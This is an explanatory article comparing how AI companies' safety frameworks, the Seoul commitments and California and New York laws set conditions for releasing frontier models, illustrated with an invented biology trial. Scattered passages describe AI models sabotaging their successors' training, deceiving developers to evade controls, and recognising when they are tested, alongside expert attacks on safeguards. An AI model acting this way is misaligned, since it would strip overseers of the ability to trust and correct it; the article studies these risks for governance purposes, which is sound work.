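# Who sets the conditions for releasing an AI model: company safety frameworks compared with standards, audits and law

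## What a release gate is and who can write one

A release gate is a decision point that an artificial intelligence model may pass only if stated conditions hold. Most gates apply before public release, but some apply earlier, before a company's own staff may use the model or before training may continue. The companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, wrote the first gates. They put them in safety frameworks, which describe how a company assesses severe risks from its models and how it decides on development and release. Since 2025 the European Union and a few US states have made parts of this practice a legal duty, while standards bodies and prospective auditors have proposed their own conditions.

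These parties often give different answers to the same questions, and a single case makes the differences easier to see.

### One model at the gate

In this invented example, a company has trained a model, Model X, and wants to sell access to it. Before release, the company recruits eighty people with a beginner's knowledge of biology. All of them get search engines and textbooks, and forty also get a version of Model X that does not refuse dangerous requests. Each person tries to write a plan for producing a known pathogen, and biosecurity experts mark the plans. Four people succeed without the model and twelve with it. The company cannot tell whether a good plan on paper would lead to a working weapon.

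The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an expert review with advisers from 30 countries, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. All three companies then released the models with the stronger protections.

Whether Model X should go ahead depends on six questions, which every regime for release gates has to answer:

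1. Which risks count? A rule about weapons and cyberattacks covers the biology result and leaves out, say, the model's usefulness for unlawful surveillance.
2. What threshold triggers action? Three times as many novices succeeded with the model as without it. Somebody has to settle, preferably beforehand, whether that is enough.
3. What evidence must the company show? Paper plans might do, or the rule might call for laboratory work or for tests by outsiders.
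4. Who decides? The power to open the gate could lie with the chief executive, a safety committee, the board or a public authority.
5. Who checks? It could be the company's own staff, a regulator, or an auditor who sees the raw test data.
6. What follows a breach? A company that releases Model X without meeting the conditions might face a fine, an order to withdraw it, bad press or nothing at all.

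The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares developers' safety practices, found that even the newer safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority.

### The terms, worked through on Model X

A capability threshold is a level of model ability, usually described in words, at which a company must add stronger safeguards or make a stronger argument for safety. METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, compares the companies' wordings in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic's threshold concerned significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making and deploying a weapon. OpenAI's threshold concerned meaningful help to novices beyond what the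 tools available in 2021 provided. Neither wording includes a number that would settle whether an apparently large gain, such as twelve successes against four, crosses the threshold.

The baseline matters as much as the wording. If the control group had used a rival's chatbot, the gap might have disappeared. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what other available models already pose. A company that judges by marginal risk alone could pass Model X as soon as a competitor had released something equally dangerous. Anthropic (2023) ruled this out in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* by measuring risk against search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' language models out of the baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom".

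An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. The trial with eighty volunteers is an evaluation of what Model X can do, and is meant to show whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can give the wrong answer if, for example, the volunteers were poor at questioning the model and a patient attacker would get more out of it. Anthropic allowed for this in 2023 by counting any ability that someone could bring out with further work costing less than 1 percent of the original training, since someone who stole the model could afford that much.

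Safeguards are measures that make a model's abilities less likely to cause harm. The company might train Model X to refuse questions about pathogens, run a second program that blocks such questions, admit only vetted customers, and protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let anyone who copied them run the model. Refusals and filters leave the underlying knowledge in place, so the capability result still holds, and the company now needs to test the model again with the safeguards switched on. If expert testers attack the protected model for 500 hours and extract a usable plan three times, those successes are evidence of residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

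Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the next edition of the same international report, found that companies' frameworks commonly call for both rounds. The first is a capability evaluation before the company adds safeguards. The second, after safeguards are in place, is either an analysis of residual risk or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within acceptable bounds.

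Suppose testers attack Model X for 500 hours and succeed three times. More testing can't determine whether that is few enough to release the model. The company needs an acceptance criterion, a rule for how much residual risk is tolerable. It could decide, for example, to release Model X if testers succeed fewer than five times. An evidence requirement specifies what the company must show before release, such as that experts attacked the model for 500 hours. The decision owner is whoever has the authority to review the result and approve or block the release.

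Acceptance criteria are the least developed part of company frameworks. Aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical limits on risk, but Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers' frameworks typically do not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve company frameworks, found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict what a company would decide or check afterwards whether it had kept them.

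That check can be narrow or broad. A compliance review establishes whether a company followed its own framework. For Model X, the reviewer would confirm that the testers spent the required 500 hours, that they succeeded three times, and that the right person signed. The reviewer would not judge whether five was a sensible limit, so a company with a reckless framework could pass. In an audit, an independent party with access to non-public information checks a company's claims and practices against stated criteria. An auditor could read the transcripts of the attacks and ask whether the eighty volunteers resembled the people one should worry about. If the criteria came from outside the company, the auditor could also find fault with the limit of five.

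An evaluation by an outside laboratory is different from both of these. Outside testers who probe Model X learn about the model, but they may not learn how the company weighed their findings, or whether it read them. Bengio and colleagues reported that, as of February 2026, there were few external assessments of whether developers complied with their frameworks, partly because no standardised external audit existed.

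### Before training, before internal use, before release

A gate at public release comes too late to prevent some harms. A thief who copies Model X from the company's servers can use it even if the company never sold access to it. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore separated the risks of using a model from the risks of merely possessing one, and set different conditions for each.

For possession, the gate stood before training, or before training could continue. Anthropic promised to have its security measures in place before it trained a model of the next risk level. The finished model can't be tested at this stage because it does not yet exist. Anthropic therefore planned to test during training, after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the amount of computation, adjusted for better training methods), and to set the tests to trigger early. It aimed for a sixfold margin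 in effective compute between the point where a test would trigger and the level of real concern. If a model falls just short of triggering the test at one check, its effective compute will have grown at most fourfold by the next, to about two thirds of the dangerous level, and training can stop there. The scheme works only if the tests find what the model can do and if ability grows about as smoothly as this calculation requires.

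The next possible gate comes before internal use. A company's researchers can work with a model long before customers do, and in that time a malicious employee or a model acting in unintended ways could do damage. For models at the higher risk level, Anthropic committed to logging internal use, keeping the records for at least 30 days, and monitoring them for harmful requests and unexpected attempts by the model to act in the real world.

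Before public release, the same policy called for experts to attack the model through every form of access the company planned to offer. The form matters because a company that sells access to Model X through its own servers can tighten a filter the next day, but a company that publishes the weights cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. Anthropic conceded that a dangerous model might be unable to pass the tests at all if its weights were to be public.

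Companies set conditions at different stages. In METR's December 2025 count, nine of twelve published frameworks contained conditions for halting a release and eight contained conditions for halting development. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

### From one company's policy to statute

The idea came in 2023 from METR, then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Anthropic describes itself as the first major AI company to publish such a policy, and its policy took effect on 19 September 2023. The British government was then preparing for the first AI Safety Summit in November, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that it encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the summit.

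Anthropic's first policy answered all six questions, and nearly every answer left the matter to Anthropic itself. The policy covered catastrophes directly caused by a model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its thresholds were "AI safety levels", loosely copied from the biosafety levels of American laboratories, and the evidence came from the company's own testing, for which it took outside advice. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reported each quarter on how well the company was following the policy. Anthropic committed to pause if training got ahead of the safety measures. If a model had already passed the next threshold, the company would lock down the model's weights and convene senior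 figures, including the chief executive, to consider deleting the weights.

The authors expected to revise all this and compared the work to building an aeroplane in flight. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, up to 3.4.

Safety frameworks spread in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework and set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. Each also promised to assess its models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would proceed only if it judged that the remaining risk was below the thresholds, and in the extreme case it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system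 at all".

The text was much softer on who decides and who checks. Companies would define the thresholds themselves, with input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. They would explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing the risks or the company's adherence. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, welcomed them in the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). He added that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

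Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework: the six named above, plus Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had issued documents of a different kind. The only consequence for companies that missed the deadline was being named on the list.

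Lawmakers then adopted the same form. In 2025 the EU issued a Code of Practice to help developers meet their duties under its AI Act, and California and New York enacted laws on frontier models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) covering events to June 2026, adds Illinois to the states with such laws. It finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Developers have since begun to write a second kind of document, the compliance framework, to meet legal duties. Anthropic, for example, published one for California's law, which requires the largest developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

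People still disagree about who should write the gate, and there are four main positions. The first is that the company should choose its own thresholds and tests and judge the results. The second is that the law should require the company to publish its own gate and follow it. The third is that a public authority or standards body should set requirements that every developer must meet. The fourth is that independent auditors should verify the developer's claims, whoever wrote the conditions.

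## Gates written by the developers themselves

Developers who want to set their own release conditions argue first that they have more access to the model than outsiders do. A company's staff trained the model, can run it with its safeguards switched off, and can read the logs of how colleagues use it. Outsiders see only what the company agrees to share. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, drew on a private version of the report and a large amount of other non-public data, both of which Anthropic supplied.

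Access to unreleased models also lets a company act quickly. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability in its framework for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. A regulator could react within a day only if it had the same access.

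The next argument is that tests go out of date. By October 2024 Anthropic had dropped the 1 percent allowance and the sixfold margin that its 2023 policy prescribed for testing. It had found that specific methods can become obsolete as research advances, and that nobody could yet predict with confidence how large the margin should be. It also admitted that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the margin. Testing every three months also pushed teams to run tests often instead of improving them. When one round finished three days late, Anthropic thought the delay had improved the results.

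Anthropic's first policy required stronger protections for models that reached a set level of ability to replicate themselves and adapt without human help. The company later decided that this level did not call for those protections. A company can correct such a mistake in weeks, whereas a statute with the same trigger would bind every developer until legislators amended it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, holds that outside assessments complement a developer's internal processes rather than replace them. METR's review fits that description, because it gave Anthropic a second opinion but left the decision with the company. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

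These arguments are stronger for test methods than for acceptance criteria. A company could revise its tests every month while somebody else decided how much risk is tolerable, because that decision depends much less on knowing how the model works. Anthropic doesn't defend company-set gates as permanent either. It writes in its current policy that third parties should probably govern all the relevant developers, and should determine whose safety arguments are adequate.

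### Four thresholds at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, has four capability thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain known types of weapon and use them. It reaches the second if it can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and a pool of perhaps a few hundred such experts worldwide.

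A third threshold covers sabotage by AI systems themselves. It applies when people rely heavily on a system, give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and can no longer dismiss the possibility that it could do lasting damage unnoticed. Anthropic expects the problem to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its safety.

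Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development has the most exact definition. It is met if the company's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of the automation of research.

Doubling means making as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline rate. If compute triples in a normal year and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as productive, effective compute grows 9-fold (3 × 3) in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two. To double the rate of progress, a developer would have to achieve roughly that 81-fold increase in a single year. The pace must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three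 model generations. The trend must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

Even this careful definition left room for dispute, as Zinner (2026) describes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. On 9 November Anthropic published a judgement that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors in a stock-market filing that the company had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

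The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". Including expected doublings is useful because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time a benchmark shows it, so a gate that waits for the benchmark takes effect late. But while an outsider can recalculate a factor of 1.97 if the company provides the data, Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for readers to check the November determination in the same way.

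### From lists of controls to strong arguments

For every threshold, Anthropic's policy lists measures the company expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and measures it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic reasons that if it paused while less careful developers went ahead, the world could end up less safe.

The industry recommendations describe arguments that developers should make. For known chemical and biological weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the model's weights. Anthropic thinks this will probably require either restrictions that users cannot reliably get around or quick detection of misuse, along with precautions against opportunistic theft. Earlier versions of the policy attached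 a specific list of controls to each level of risk. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models, and a developer may swap one control for another as long as the argument holds.

This makes compliance harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with access can check whether a company has a listed control, such as two-person approval for copying the weights, without judging the overall risk. When the policy calls for a strong argument instead, a reviewer has to decide whether the argument is strong, and the policy has no number for "significantly more likely". Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

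The difference between Anthropic's plan and the industry recommendation matters more for some thresholds than for others. For known weapons, the two are nearly the same. Anthropic commits to keeping filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It also commits to controlling which trusted users may bypass them, paying outsiders for finding weaknesses, and maintaining its security controls. It expects these measures to satisfy the industry recommendation continuously, but gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

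For new weapons, Anthropic's own plan is less demanding than its recommendation to the industry. It recommends protection good enough that even a well-resourced group would be unlikely to break the filters reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen model weights. Anthropic equates this roughly with level 4 on a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. For itself, it plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on early detection. Anthropic could therefore release a model that crosses this threshold, carry out its whole plan, and still fall short of its recommendation. It would have to discuss the shortfall publicly, and a few further commitments, which depend on what competitors do, could require it to delay the release.

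### Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes the discussion in Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and activities as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly available model and some that only Anthropic's staff use, including at least those the company has used for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Anthropic's reports follow a calendar schedule, so a new model can go on sale between two of them. To close part of this gap, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It has 30 days to publish an analysis after concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. An internal model can therefore be in use for weeks before anyone outside the company reads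 about the risk.

Anthropic's Risk Reports must state which threats the company considered, what the tests found, which safeguards are in place and how well they work. For each threat, Anthropic assesses the residual risk in absolute terms. If it uses marginal risk as part of its justification for going ahead, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to raise awareness of the danger and encourage regulation.

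The report ends its risk analysis with an overall assessment and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks. This is the closest the policy comes to an acceptance criterion. It sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough expected benefit could in principle justify a large risk. The company's leadership weighs the benefits against the risks.

The contents pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August outline a full argument of this kind. The part on sabotage by misaligned models rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that harm from known misalignment is likely to be low, and that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Four strands of evidence support the last of these claims: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong, a review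 of the actual training, and a direct assessment of the models' behaviour. Each strand alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can support a stronger conclusion if they are reasonably independent. Several strands could fail at once if the models can recognise when someone is testing them, a possibility Anthropic lists among the limitations.

Readers can follow such an argument and find the weak step, which few earlier company frameworks made possible, but they still depend on Anthropic for the facts. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed the reports for their transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

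Anthropic has also gone further than its written plan. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent potential misuse. Three weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had declared that its threshold for automated research was met. Its own plan for that threshold contains security projects, comprehensive logging of AI development and alignment tests, but no pause. Defenders of company-set gates can cite the episode as evidence that a developer will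 hold back a product when its own rules do not force it to, though Anthropic also chose the conditions for resuming.

### Two levels at OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels for each. A High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). An internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards suffice, and management decides.

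*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, explains how the safeguards the framework requires depend on the kind of harm. A High biological capability requires security controls to protect the weights and, if outsiders will have access to the model, safeguards against misuse. A High cyber capability requires the same, and probably also safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour if the company uses it widely internally. A High self-improvement capability requires only security controls. Filters on the public product address customers who ask for a pathogen recipe, but they do nothing about a model that speeds up AI research inside the company.

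A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement when its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the overall speed of AI progress. Anthropic warns that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its results. The same company could therefore pass OpenAI's High level well before it reached Anthropic's threshold.

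In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities, as the AI Lab Watch post observed, so the level had a trigger but no stated conditions for release. On 1 September 2026, after its August notice, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it began a limited release two days later. A Critical finding therefore does not prevent OpenAI from releasing a model. It changes the safeguards the company must have in place, and the company itself judges whether they are enough.

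### Safety cases, outcomes and a number

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company set these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, and machine-learning research. It took a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. The company runs early-warning tests that should alert it before a model reaches a critical level.

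Once a model reaches a critical level, DeepMind's staff prepare a safety case showing how they have reduced the risk to a manageable level. A corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release, whereas one of Anthropic's Risk Reports may come several months after a launch. For the critical levels on machine-learning research, DeepMind extended its review to large-scale internal use. Neither DeepMind's "manageable" nor Anthropic's "strong" is defined by a number.

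Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 started from catastrophic scenarios and sorted models by how much they would help someone carry one out. If a model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk, Meta would stop development. If a model gave significant uplift without making the scenario possible, Meta would not release it until mitigations had reduced the risk. It could release other models. The rule is blunter than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, perhaps because Meta published the weights of its main models at the time and so could not rely on filters.

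xAI used numbers. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 it set an acceptance criterion for misuse: the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, that is, requests for help with things such as biological weapons. A second limit was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure makes statements that contradict what it otherwise gives as true. Anyone with the test questions could rerun these tests and see whether the model passed, which is impossible with a word like "manageable".

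A clear limit can still be too lenient. If every attempt at a forbidden question had an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer, a person who tried twenty times would get at least one answer with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse the same question every time, but a determined attacker also varies the wording. The limit on dishonesty also looks lenient, since a model can pass it with a rate of 49 percent.

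### One biology result at five gates

Twelve of forty novices succeeded using Model X, compared with four of forty without it. Expert attackers later bypassed its safeguards three times in 500 hours. The five companies' rules treat these results differently.

| Company | Biological condition that the trial bears on | What follows if a model meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making or obtaining known weapons and deploying them | Filters and security at least as strong as the present ones |
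| OpenAI (High) | Meaningful help to novices beyond the tools of 2021 | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | A safety case that a governance body accepts before general release |
| Meta (High, 2025) | Significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario | No release until mitigations lower the risk |
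| xAI (2025) | None: the numeric limit concerns refusals | Release if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries |

The trial is most damaging under OpenAI's wording. The trial's control group had roughly the tools of a novice in 2021, so the whole gap between four and twelve counts, and would count just as much if a rival already sold an equally helpful chatbot. Under Meta's wording, the rival's chatbot could change the conclusion, because a model does not uniquely enable what people can already do by other means.

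Google DeepMind would have to use the result to estimate expected harm. In the trial, planning succeeds in 30 percent of attempts with the model and 10 percent without it. Suppose that only one in a hundred successful plans also succeeds in the laboratory. The chance that a novice obtains a weapon then rises from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. Whether this adds severe harm depends on how many people would try and how many people each success would kill, which the trial doesn't measure. DeepMind's staff could reasonably treat the result as an alert and keep testing, even if OpenAI's staff declared a High capability from the same transcripts.

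The trial is irrelevant to xAI's limit, which depends only on the share of restricted queries a model answers. A version of Model X that answered 4 percent would pass and one that answered 6 percent would fail, whether the answers were complete recipes or useless.

The three successful attacks are harder to judge because none of the five rules sets a permitted number of successes per hour of attack. At Anthropic, the natural comparison is with the company's earlier filters, and Model X meets the condition if those failed more often. The testers' skill also matters, since three successes by mediocre testers are more worrying than three by the best available. Anthropic has tried to strengthen this part of its testing. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system to attack its biological weapons filters and compared the system with outside participants in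 reward schemes that ran between April and September 2026. The company wanted the system to match or exceed the participants' combined findings, and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

The frameworks diverge further over models that could help experts. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare specialists needed to make a new one. It gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1 and released Claude Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards it had used before.

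MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, questions the evidence for the second half of that judgement. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for this threshold, an RNA sequence design task, with an earlier model on 28 May 2026. They urged the company to develop new tests with third parties and to run more trials with human participants. A company that sets its own gate has to keep replacing its tests if they go out of date as quickly as developers argue, and the critique suggests that Anthropic had not replaced them fast enough.

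If the judgement had gone the other way, Anthropic's plan would have called for extending its existing kind of protection to a wider range of biological uses. OpenAI's Critical level covers a similar ability, helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, and requires safeguards during development. Under Meta's 2025 rule, the same finding would have ended development if nobody could mitigate the risk.

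## Laws that make developers publish their gates and keep to them

A developer that sets its own gate can also ignore it, or change it without telling anyone. California and New York have passed laws that let a developer design its own gate but require it to publish its rules and follow them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called this approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out the case for it. Governments may lock in rules that do not work if they regulate early, but waiting may leave people open to serious harm. Under California's law, the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies check the companies' claims, and the evidence that builds up can inform later rules.

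The Carnegie paper treats the law as a first step. It calls on California to strengthen the evaluation of models, make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Three contributors have since moved to organisations that the law directly concerns: one writer to Anthropic, another to the California agency that receives developers' reports, and an adviser to OpenAI.

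### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

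SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by its cause. A single incident must kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
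- evade the control of its developer or user.

A criminal gang that closely directs a model through a cyberattack therefore appears to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does.

The definition also excludes risk from information that people can already find in similar form outside foundation models. A company could not excuse Model X by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. Anthropic used much the same baseline in its first policy in 2023.

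A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. It has to describe how it sets and tests capability thresholds, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews both when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how it:

- uses outside assessors;
- draws on technical standards and industry practice;
- protects unreleased weights;
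- responds to incidents;
- manages risks from internal use;
- makes sure its staff carry all this out;
- updates the framework.

Because the duty is to describe an approach, a company that seldom uses outside assessors could probably satisfy that item by explaining as much.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outsiders took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. Companies can put this information in a system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model.

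Suppose the framework for Model X calls for 500 hours of expert attacks and permits release if fewer than five succeed. If three succeed, the company can lawfully release the model as long as it publishes its report. If it stopped the attacks after 300 hours and released the model, it would break its own framework, and the state could seek a penalty. But SB 53 doesn't cap the number of successful attacks a framework may allow, so the company could raise its limit from five to fifty if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

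Some duties begin before release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition covers a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with the weights or after loss of control, and a catastrophe of the kind the law describes. It also covers one case in which no harm has to have happened yet, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. That counts only if the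 deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed certain categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Near misses in those categories may therefore go unreported, which is a weakness in a law meant to produce evidence.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed protection for contractors before the bill passed. METR notes that other employees in California already have protection when they report that their employer has broken a statute. Employees covered by SB 53 may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company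 is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how a developer manages it, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. A large developer can be fined for a missing document, an unreported incident, a prohibited statement or a failure to follow its framework. The penalty clause does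 not mention smaller developers, although they too must publish basic reports and report incidents.

### How New York differs

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text in New York State Senate's *S. 8828* follows SB 53 closely, with these main differences:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
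| Ordinary incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
| Alternative schedule for internal-use summaries | The developer chooses it | The supervising office must agree to it |
| Supervision | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services also has general power to make rules |
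| Filing needed to operate | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |

Lawyers and researchers disagree about how much the words "in detail" add. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, treats the two states' framework requirements as identical, while METR reads New York's as more demanding. The new office could settle this, since it can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers will pay the office's running costs.

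### No limit on risk and no power to block a release

Neither law sets a level of acceptable risk. A developer must describe how it weighs test results and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but it sets its own standard for that decision.

Neither law gives officials the power to approve a release beforehand or to stop one because the model is unsafe. New York's law comes closest in form, because it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement must give names, addresses, owners and contacts, not evidence about the model. The penalty for failing to file it is $1,000 a day.

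The two laws also do not prescribe particular tests, require an outside evaluation, or give the supervising agency the right to test a model. Illinois has a similar law that adds annual independent audits from 2028. In California and New York, verification depends on what companies publish and report, what employees disclose, and whether the Attorney General is willing to investigate and sue.

Legislators in both states had first passed stricter bills. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have safety protocols and a way to shut down a model in place before they began training it. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill would also have required annual independent audits and set penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation.

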